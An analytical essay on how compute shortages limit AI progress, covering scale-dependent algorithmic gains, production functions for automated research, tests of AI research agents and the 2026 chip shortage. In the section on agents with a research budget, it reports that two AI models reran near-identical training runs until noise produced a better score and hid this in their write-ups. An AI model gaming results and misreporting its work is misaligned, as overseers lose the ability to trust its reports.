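LSTM error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

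C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. On logarithmic scales, the remaining error falls along a straight line for each design, and the Transformer's line is steeper. The saving is the LSTM's compute divided by the compute a Transformer needs to reach the same error. It grows in proportion to C^0.28, where 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. If the lines were parallel, the saving would be the same at every level of compute.

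| LSTM training run (FLOP) | Error reached | Transformer run with the same error (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7-fold |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26-fold |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340-fold |
| 10^24 | 2.88 | 8.2 × 10^20 | 1,200-fold |

Another improvement that saves more compute at larger scales came from changing how developers divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. From 2020 they followed a rule that favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022 the study that produced the Chinchilla model showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but about 7 at 10^23 FLOP.

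With these two changes included, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold reduction in compute by 2023. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that reduction is scale-dependent. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together contribute about 1,250-fold, and everything else contributes less than threefold. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small innovations could explain the gap between this total and 22,000-fold.

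If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and nobody invented new methods, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still grow about 1.5-fold a year, according to the fitted curves. The usual estimates would count that growth as algorithmic progress, even though the methods had not changed. A developer whose compute stopped growing would lose this part of the yearly gain, however good its researchers were.

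The size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiments went up to about 10^18 FLOP, so the last three rows of the table extend the lines far beyond the data. If the gap between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold total would become 485-fold or about 36,000-fold. Epoch AI's Anson Ho objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the way the effect depends on scale might change at larger scales. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve predicts.

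Scale dependence could also be stronger than these figures imply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only a few parts of the network for each token, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two later studies, one that found a sevenfold saving for runs of 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving for runs of 10^20. Although their estimates differ, both studies found that the saving grows with compute.

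### Methods that lose in small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They estimated from published results that the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts by a factor of 7 to 11, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations they examined each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

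They then tested five innovations in two versions of a small GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. A figure below 1 in the table means the innovation wasted compute.

| Innovation | Class | Saving at 50 million parameters | Saving at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
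| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent ones together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two innovations simplify attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic but moves less data inside the chip, so it saved hardly any operations but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

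The savings from the supposedly compute-independent innovations shrank by about half when the model doubled in size. If that continued, these innovations would save little compute at the frontier, and progress on fixed compute would be harder than Sanderson and colleagues conclude. But two model sizes can't establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, long before training was complete. Some of the results also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower error than the unmodified version, which by their definition means a saving factor of at least 1, but they report 0.96.

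Small experiments can mislead researchers about which methods will work in large models. A laboratory that could train only the 50-million-parameter model would have rejected sparse attention, which large models use to handle long texts. Alex Paino found at OpenAI that other ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. A developer short of experimental compute would therefore miss good methods and waste some of its large runs on bad ones.

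### What 36 innovations cost to discover

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and recorded how much hardware the researchers had. The table shows how many of the 36 would have fitted under various limits on total operations.

| Limit on experiments (FLOP) | Equivalent work at 30% of peak speed | Innovations within the limit |
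|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | One H100 for 4 days | 14 |
| 10^21 | One H100 for 39 days | 18 |
| 10^22 | One H100 for a year | 24 |
| 10^23 | About 10 H100s for a year | 29 |
| 10^24 | About 100 H100s for a year | 36 |

Even a limit of the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or of eight H100s per developer, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods unless they are extremely tight.

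Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations to develop. Most of these nine rearrange the same arithmetic so that many chips can share it, so their inventors needed a large cluster, but only for a short test. One team used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. A limit on chips would prevent such work, but a developer with only a few chips has little use for these methods anyway.

The compute used per innovation, leaving out the nine, grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Eight of the 36 innovations in his catalogue date from 2024, and these already look very different from the average. A limit of 10^21 FLOP would have ruled out all eight, and a limit of 10^22 would have allowed only one. The increase may mean that ideas needing little compute are running out, or only that researchers with more chips ran bigger experiments than they needed.

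These amounts are still tiny for the leading companies. A developer with a million H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour. Yet OpenAI used far more compute for experiments in 2024 than for final training runs, which suggests that discoveries take more compute than the catalogue indicates.

This is partly because published papers leave out most failed attempts, and often the later tests that show whether a method still works in large models. Barnett acknowledges both gaps. If each innovation actually took ten times the published compute, every count in the table would move down a row, and a limit of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 14 innovations instead of 18. The catalogue also omits whatever the leading companies have kept secret. But researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and abandoned unpromising ones sooner.

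### Easy to find, but worth more at scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally, although the Transformer alone accounts for most of the compute saving that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured. To combine the two results, suppose that governments had limited all experiments and training runs to 10^21 FLOP from 2017 onwards. Researchers could still have invented the Transformer, which took a twenty-fifth of that compute. At this limit, it would reduce the compute needed by about 180-fold compared with an LSTM, instead of 1,200-fold at 10^24 FLOP.

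The study behind the Chinchilla correction used about 10^23 FLOP, so the limit would have prevented it. But the correction reduces the compute needed for a run of 10^21 FLOP by less than a factor of two, so developers would have lost little without it. In this example, the limit does harm mainly by reducing the benefit of the Transformer.

The Chinchilla correction suggests that methods that can be discovered only in large experiments may often be methods that only large runs need. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two likely reasons why developers followed the wrong rule for years. The mistake made little difference until their runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs at different sizes.

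A frontier developer whose compute stops growing is better off than one under such a low limit. It keeps the full saving from the Transformer at its current scale and loses only the extra saving that further growth would have brought. It can also still test some ideas in large models. Whether it can keep improving depends on how many new methods help at a constant scale.

### How fast methods improve at constant compute

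*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay from September 2026, reports the most direct test. The test combined public training recipes and text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and used up to 10^19 FLOP to train models on the combinations. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. With the newest recipe and data together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 per year.

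This is much slower than the usual estimate of threefold a year. If training compute froze, progress would continue at 17% of its old rate instead of 42%. A year's worth of progress at the old rate would then take almost six years instead of 28 months.

Other small-scale comparisons give faster rates. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using a program called nanochat. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that about sixfold of this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and eightfold from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,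 credit better algorithms with a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's error, or 2.5-fold a year. A frozen developer that matched these rates would progress at 25% or 36% of its old pace.

Some of these gains have a limit. For example, engineers can make better use of their chips only until the chips are busy 100% of the time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, probably total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its February 2026 revision raised this guess from an earlier three- to fivefold after readers objected, and moved methods for handling long texts into a separate category without estimating their value. The essay's author has never trained a language model and describes the figures as rough.

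Data is the hardest part to extrapolate. The gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* came mainly from choosing better pages from the same collection of web text, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by re-sorting a fixed collection. Careful selection helps a small model because it can't absorb much, but a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. However, none of these experiments include text that stronger models write for weaker ones, or material that companies pay experts to produce.

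*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares released models instead of running experiments. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, with only a 7.5-fold gain from methods that all developers share. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a company with average methods, unlike the leader, could gain a lot on fixed compute by learning the best company's methods.

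Recent progress fits the pessimistic figures less well. Anson Ho observes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than innovations that depend on scale. But developers' total compute was still growing, and they could use the compute not spent on training to produce that data.

### Whether the past is a guide to a freeze

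Forethought used the first version of the LSTM experiments to estimate how quickly efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months as frontier compute grew. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the Transformer. A developer with frozen compute that had already adopted the Transformer would need another invention of that importance to match the 13-month pace.

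Scale dependence could also mean that if compute were frozen at today's scale, researchers would have more left to discover than the record at 10^18 FLOP suggests. Each scale may have its own useful methods, and few researchers have had enough compute to look for those that work at 10^26 FLOP. Forethought treats this as a reason for uncertainty in both directions, and experiments on small models can't settle the question.

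Researchers may also have found methods that favour large runs because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what is at stake. Instead of simply multiplying the efficiency of methods, A, by training compute, C, they use:

capability = min(A, C) × C

The smaller of the two numbers now limits the benefit from methods. If C is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 50 adds nothing. If C then rises to 50, capability reaches 2,500. If AI works this way, a freeze on compute would soon end progress, although researchers could keep collecting methods for later use.

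But a company that expects to have ten times as many chips in two years has little reason to look for methods that work best on the chips it has now. If it expected a long shortage, it would look for them, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues call this redirection "directed technical change". Such a shift is plausible, but the best-funded developers have never had to work this way for long, so nobody knows how much they would find.

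Scale-dependent methods mostly help laws that limit the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.57-fold a year, 100 hidden H100s could match what takes 10^26 FLOP today in about ten years, compared with 4.2 years at a threefold yearly fall. Forethought therefore sees less need for governments to also restrict research. It is more sceptical of plans to let training runs grow while holding back better methods, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

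### Reinforcement learning

Almost all of this evidence concerns pretraining, while many of the gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning. There is reason to expect reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a developer lets a model try each problem 64 times. A small model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt has only a 6% chance of solving the problem at least once, so it usually learns nothing. A larger model with a 10% chance on each attempt almost always has a success to learn from.

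Forethought reports that small models also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but knows of no experiment that measures how the saving changes with compute. Anson Ho cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning methods changed the slope of the training curve, as the Transformer did in pretraining. He adds that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought of it in 2019.

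This kind of dependence would affect developers differently. A leading developer whose compute stopped growing would already have models large enough to learn from their own attempts, and could keep giving them new problems. A developer with far fewer chips might know the same methods but be unable to use them unless it started from someone else's open-weight model.

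## Can automated researchers make up for missing experiments?

A developer short of chips for experiments could still have plenty of researchers if AI systems do the research. Training a human researcher takes years, but a company can start another copy of a model in minutes. The copies can think of ideas, write code and study old results. But to test an idea, they usually have to train a model with it, which takes compute. How fast AI could advance on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

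### Labour and experiments in one formula

Economists use a production function to calculate how much output a combination of inputs yields. For AI research the usual one is

R = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, meaning the speed at which methods improve. E is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three start at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter compared with labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution:

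σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is below 1, labour and experiments are complements, and more of one soon becomes useless without more of the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. The growth model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in which only experiments matter, corresponds to σ = 0 with surplus labour.

Suppose AI systems multiply research labour by 1,000 while experimental compute stays at 1, and α is 0.5. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output only doubles:

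R = [0.5 + 0.5 × 1000^(−1)]^(−1) = 1/0.5005 ≈ 2

With σ = 1, the formula becomes E^0.5 × L^0.5, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, and output rises by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises 266-fold:

R = [0.5 + 0.5 × 1000^0.5]^2 = 16.3^2 ≈ 266

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of labour.

| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Highest possible |
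|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, output cannot exceed α^(1/ρ), however much labour is added. This ceiling falls as α, the weight on experiments, rises. At σ = 0.71, the ceiling is 20 if α is 0.3, 5.7 if α is 0.5, and 2.4 if α is 0.7.

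The results in the table range only from 1.8 to 4.3 with ten times the labour. The first speed-ups from AI researchers will therefore be weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling, or where it is.

### When a developer loses experiments

The same formula gives the amount of labour a developer would need to keep improving its methods at the previous rate after losing some of its experimental compute.

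| σ | Labour needed if experiments fall by half | If they fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0.71 | 2.6 times | No amount is enough |
| 0.83 | 2.2 times | 81 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

A developer could probably make up for a moderate loss unless σ is very low. After a severe loss, σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 give very different answers, although economists would have trouble telling the two values apart in real data.

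AI researchers also need chips of their own. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the labour of a company that uses them as

L = H + A × K/c

H is the human staff, K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, c is the compute each AI researcher initially needs, and A is the efficiency of the company's methods. Suppose AI does nearly all the research and the company loses half of its research compute. It can then run only half as many experiments and half as many AI researchers, so its output halves whatever σ is. A company that relied on human researchers and kept them all would lose only 29% of its output at σ = 1. So automation can make research more sensitive to a sudden shortage of chips.

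Over a longer period, research labour is restored as better methods raise A, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, who may raise A even faster. If the compute needed to run a given model falls threefold a year, close to the estimate by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, fixed chips could run 1,000 times as many researchers after a little over six years. The runaway version of this loop is called a software intelligence explosion.

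Whitfill and Wu work out when such an explosion is possible on fixed chips. If σ is below 1, the fixed chips prevent it unless ideas get easier to find as methods improve, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, it depends on whether the growing number of researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even unlimited labour would make methods improve only about six times as fast. Tom Davidson replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI research, and that abundant researchers could get far more out of each chip.

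Automated researchers could get more successful ideas from the same chips in three ways, illustrated here with invented numbers. If they learn to predict a method's value from runs a tenth as large, they can do ten times as many tests. If better judgement raises the share of ideas that work from one in 20 to one in five, the same number of tests yields four times as many successes. If half of all runs are failures that researchers can spot and stop a tenth of the way through, the same chips fit 1.8 times as many runs. Together these gains would multiply the number of successes about 70-fold.

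Davidson also points out that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around a plentiful input, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey he cites was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

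Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1 and the ceiling at 32 or higher. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. If better methods alone raised it threefold a year, that would take more than ten years. A much smaller speed-up would be enough to offset a shortage of computing power.

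### Experiments near the frontier

The disagreement is partly about what to count as an experiment. Davidson argues that the number of experiments grows along with labour, and the ceiling rises with it, because when methods become twice as efficient, a developer can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. Better methods don't increase the number of these, because a developer can still do only 100 runs that each use 1% of its compute.

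Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen for a decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, and yet methods kept improving. But a company's own capacity matters more than the world's. OpenAI nearly doubled its research spending in 2025 while training GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so it could probably run more near-frontier experiments than before. Staff numbers also grew throughout the decade, which may have hidden the effect of fewer large experiments.

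Small experiments are less reliable when improvements depend on scale, because some of the best methods look useless in small models. Automated researchers might be able to predict these cases by thinking more carefully, but they would need some large runs to check their predictions. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, but he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend one.

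Training time is another limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that training each new generation of models could take months, however quickly researchers work. If each run took three months, a 100,000-fold gain in a year would require each of four generations to be about 18 times better than the last. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but each generation would then improve less.

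### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff, pay, chip rental prices and research compute. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should use much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures the strength of that response.

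Measuring experiments in operations gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, while measuring them as the number of near-frontier runs a company could afford gave −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With α = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output about 330-fold if σ were 2.58, but would not raise it if σ were 0.

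The results differ because operations got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of an operation halves and the largest training run becomes ten times as large, a test at a tenth of frontier scale costs five times as much as before. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is priced by the operation, they were switching to the cheaper input, which suggests that the inputs are substitutes. If it is priced by the near-frontier experiment, they kept buying an input that was getting more expensive, as if they couldn't do without it, which suggests that the inputs are complements.

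Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent over nine times as much on other research and development that year as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but any change over time could distort both. In the near-frontier version, the assumption also keeps the number of experiments constant, so the estimate comes entirely from changes in staff and prices.

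The higher figure is not robust either. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. That is too close to 1 for the data to show whether there is a ceiling. They also note that if the simpler version were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer. Their data hardly narrow the range that Davidson and his critics were already debating, and the data come from years when people did almost all the research.

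### Giving AI agents a research budget

Experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents could do the research at all. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models had to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced the technique.

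Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and they hid this or barely mentioned it in their write-ups.

These failures suggest a lack of research skill more than a lack of compute. If the GPUs were H100s running at 30% of peak speed, each model had about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is more than the published experiments used for half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The models also used some of this compute on runs that could not have produced useful information. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data, and so did not have to discover it, still fell short of its results.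 However, a developer with a million H100s could use the same 3,000 GPU-hours in 11 seconds, so the test is weak evidence of what these models could do with a frontier laboratory's resources.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a broader task. The agents received the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for GPU experiments. Running on Claude Opus 4.8, they did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and firmly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

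Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. More labour of this kind would not have helped much, and a lack of chips was not the obvious obstacle. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but the agents' own automated reviewers never accepted the work either.

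More skilled researchers can also learn more from each experiment. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The best models did far better than the rest because they chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results more sensibly. This is some evidence for Davidson's claim that better researchers need fewer experiments. However, none of the models found a fundamentally new method, and experiments on small training runs need the least computing power.

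### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI agents can speed up human researchers without being able to run a project alone, which could explain why METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, despite the results of these tests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help the doubling would require. If larger training runs contribute as before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. With σ = 1 and equal weights for labour and experiments, that requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she suggests that the figure today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12.

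These numbers fit very different ceilings. If labour has risen 12-fold and methods improve twice as fast on the same experimental compute, the formula with equal weights gives a σ of about 0.55 and a ceiling of 2.3 times the old speed, which Anthropic would nearly have reached. If methods improve three times as fast, σ would be about 0.84 and the ceiling about 40 times the old speed. Both estimates leave aside the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

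However, Anthropic's experimental compute was probably not constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect. Of the 80% that METR attributes to AI, 44 percentage points would then come from AI labour and 36 from the additional compute.

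By this formula, ten times as much labour speeds up research tenfold if compute grows with it, but only 3.5-fold if compute stays fixed. A compute shortage would then remove much of the speedup that automated researchers could provide. However, Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's total compute spending at about fourfold a year. This fits his argument, but the figure includes the cost of serving customers.

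According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up. The estimated speed-up falls from about twofold to 1.4-fold when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. As Mowshowitz points out, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to experimental compute.

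### Work that people still do

Google DeepMind's assessment of its own Gemini 4 Argon model is more cautious. According to FutureSearch, which publishes AI forecasts, the model card lists one threshold for automating machine-learning research and another for accelerating it, and Argon had reached neither. FutureSearch estimated about a 30% chance that DeepMind would report crossing such a threshold by late 2027. Both thresholds concern what AI can contribute as a researcher, so Argon's result is no evidence about how much a shortage of experiments would slow research.

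The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If this work takes up a tenth of research time and AI can't take it over, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly and chips are unlimited.

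## How tight the shortage of 2026 was, and whether it will last

The leading AI companies had more computing power in 2026 than ever before, but demand for their models grew faster. For most of the year they had to decide which customers and projects would get less computing power than they requested, and the price of renting chips rose steeply.

### Spring: usage caps and rising rents

Much of the new demand came from agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own and use far more tokens than a chatbot conversation. OpenAI's service for software developers handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in little over three months, passing $30 billion in April. If revenue is a fair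 guide to use, demand for Claude also more than tripled. Anthropic's compute had grown 5.7-fold in 2025, or only about 1.5-fold every three months.

In late March Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours and temporarily doubled them at quiet times. Outages had been frequent since mid-February. Over the 90 days to April 8, its service for developers worked 98.95% of the time, which means it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud companies usually offer 99.99%, which would have allowed 13 minutes. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages. When Anthropic capped peak use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

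OpenAI was short of chips too. It said it would close its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was having to shelve projects. Windsurf, a coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas in March, and GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, in April.

Rents rose at the same time. On the Ornn Compute Price Index, an hour on a Blackwell chip went from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. These are short-term rents, and most chips are rented for at least six months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Most analysts had expected older chips like the H100 to get much cheaper once Blackwell arrived. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis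 looked for just 64 older chips, half the providers it asked had none. Some companies divided up their chips and sublet them. The cloud company CoreWeave began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, who had previously signed for one year.

### Summer and autumn: even rich companies go short

Some very rich customers could not get all the computing power they wanted either. In June, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because Google lacked the capacity, according to a Financial Times report described in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful posts and scams. It told staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved more of the work to its own model, Muse Spark. Google also restricted several other clients, though less severely. Meta was limited even though it was one of the five developers with the most compute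 of their own.

In October the Wall Street Journal's *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) described similar fights within companies. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer. Less than two years later, the article reports, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Meanwhile, venture-capital firms were advertising access to chips to attract start-ups.

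### November: some rents fall

In late November SemiAnalysis told its clients that prices for Nvidia's chips were starting to fall. Parekh (2026) gives the main figures in *AI*. SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, a fall of 20% to 35%. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, and SpaceX offered them to new customers for about $5 an hour when the market rate was $6.53. On Ornn's index, the rent for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October. Since early November, rents had fallen 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200, the standard Blackwell chip.

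The Information described a sudden excess of supply. Its article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* also reported that, according to brokers, some start-ups had rented too many servers and were quietly looking for someone to take them over. In spring, by contrast, tenants had sublet chips because there were hardly any available.

Elon Musk disputed that the market was weakening. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he says that only deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper. He says that some tightly connected clusters, which developers need for large training runs, cost considerably more than before, and that the average rent SpaceX charged was rising. Musk has an interest in saying this because SpaceX rents out chips, but his account fits the reported price cut, which was for small clusters. SpaceX had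 been charging small customers more than it charged Anthropic and Google, and the cut only removed the difference.

Musk and Anthropic also disagree about whether Anthropic will keep renting computing power from SpaceX. An Anthropic executive told analysts in November that the companies' agreement would not run past the middle of 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent much more, and that Google wanted more as well.

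The 50,000 H200s are weak evidence of falling demand. Their peak speed is about the same as that of 50,000 H100s, or 4% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and Anthropic may be switching to newer chips. SpaceX had other reasons to cut prices early, since most of its leases are short and Nvidia's next generation of chips will arrive in large numbers in 2027. A new US rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in Southeast Asia may also send more chips to the American market.

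A similar dip in June misled traders. The B200's rental price reached $6.11 an hour on May 30 and then fell back, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would set a new high, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By November 28 it was $9.52. It had risen 4.7% that week while the B300's fell 5.7%, as EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports. The November falls look like some relief for small tenants, but a Blackwell chip still cost roughly three times as much to rent as in early spring. The price indexes may not be strictly comparable.

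### Did research go short as well?

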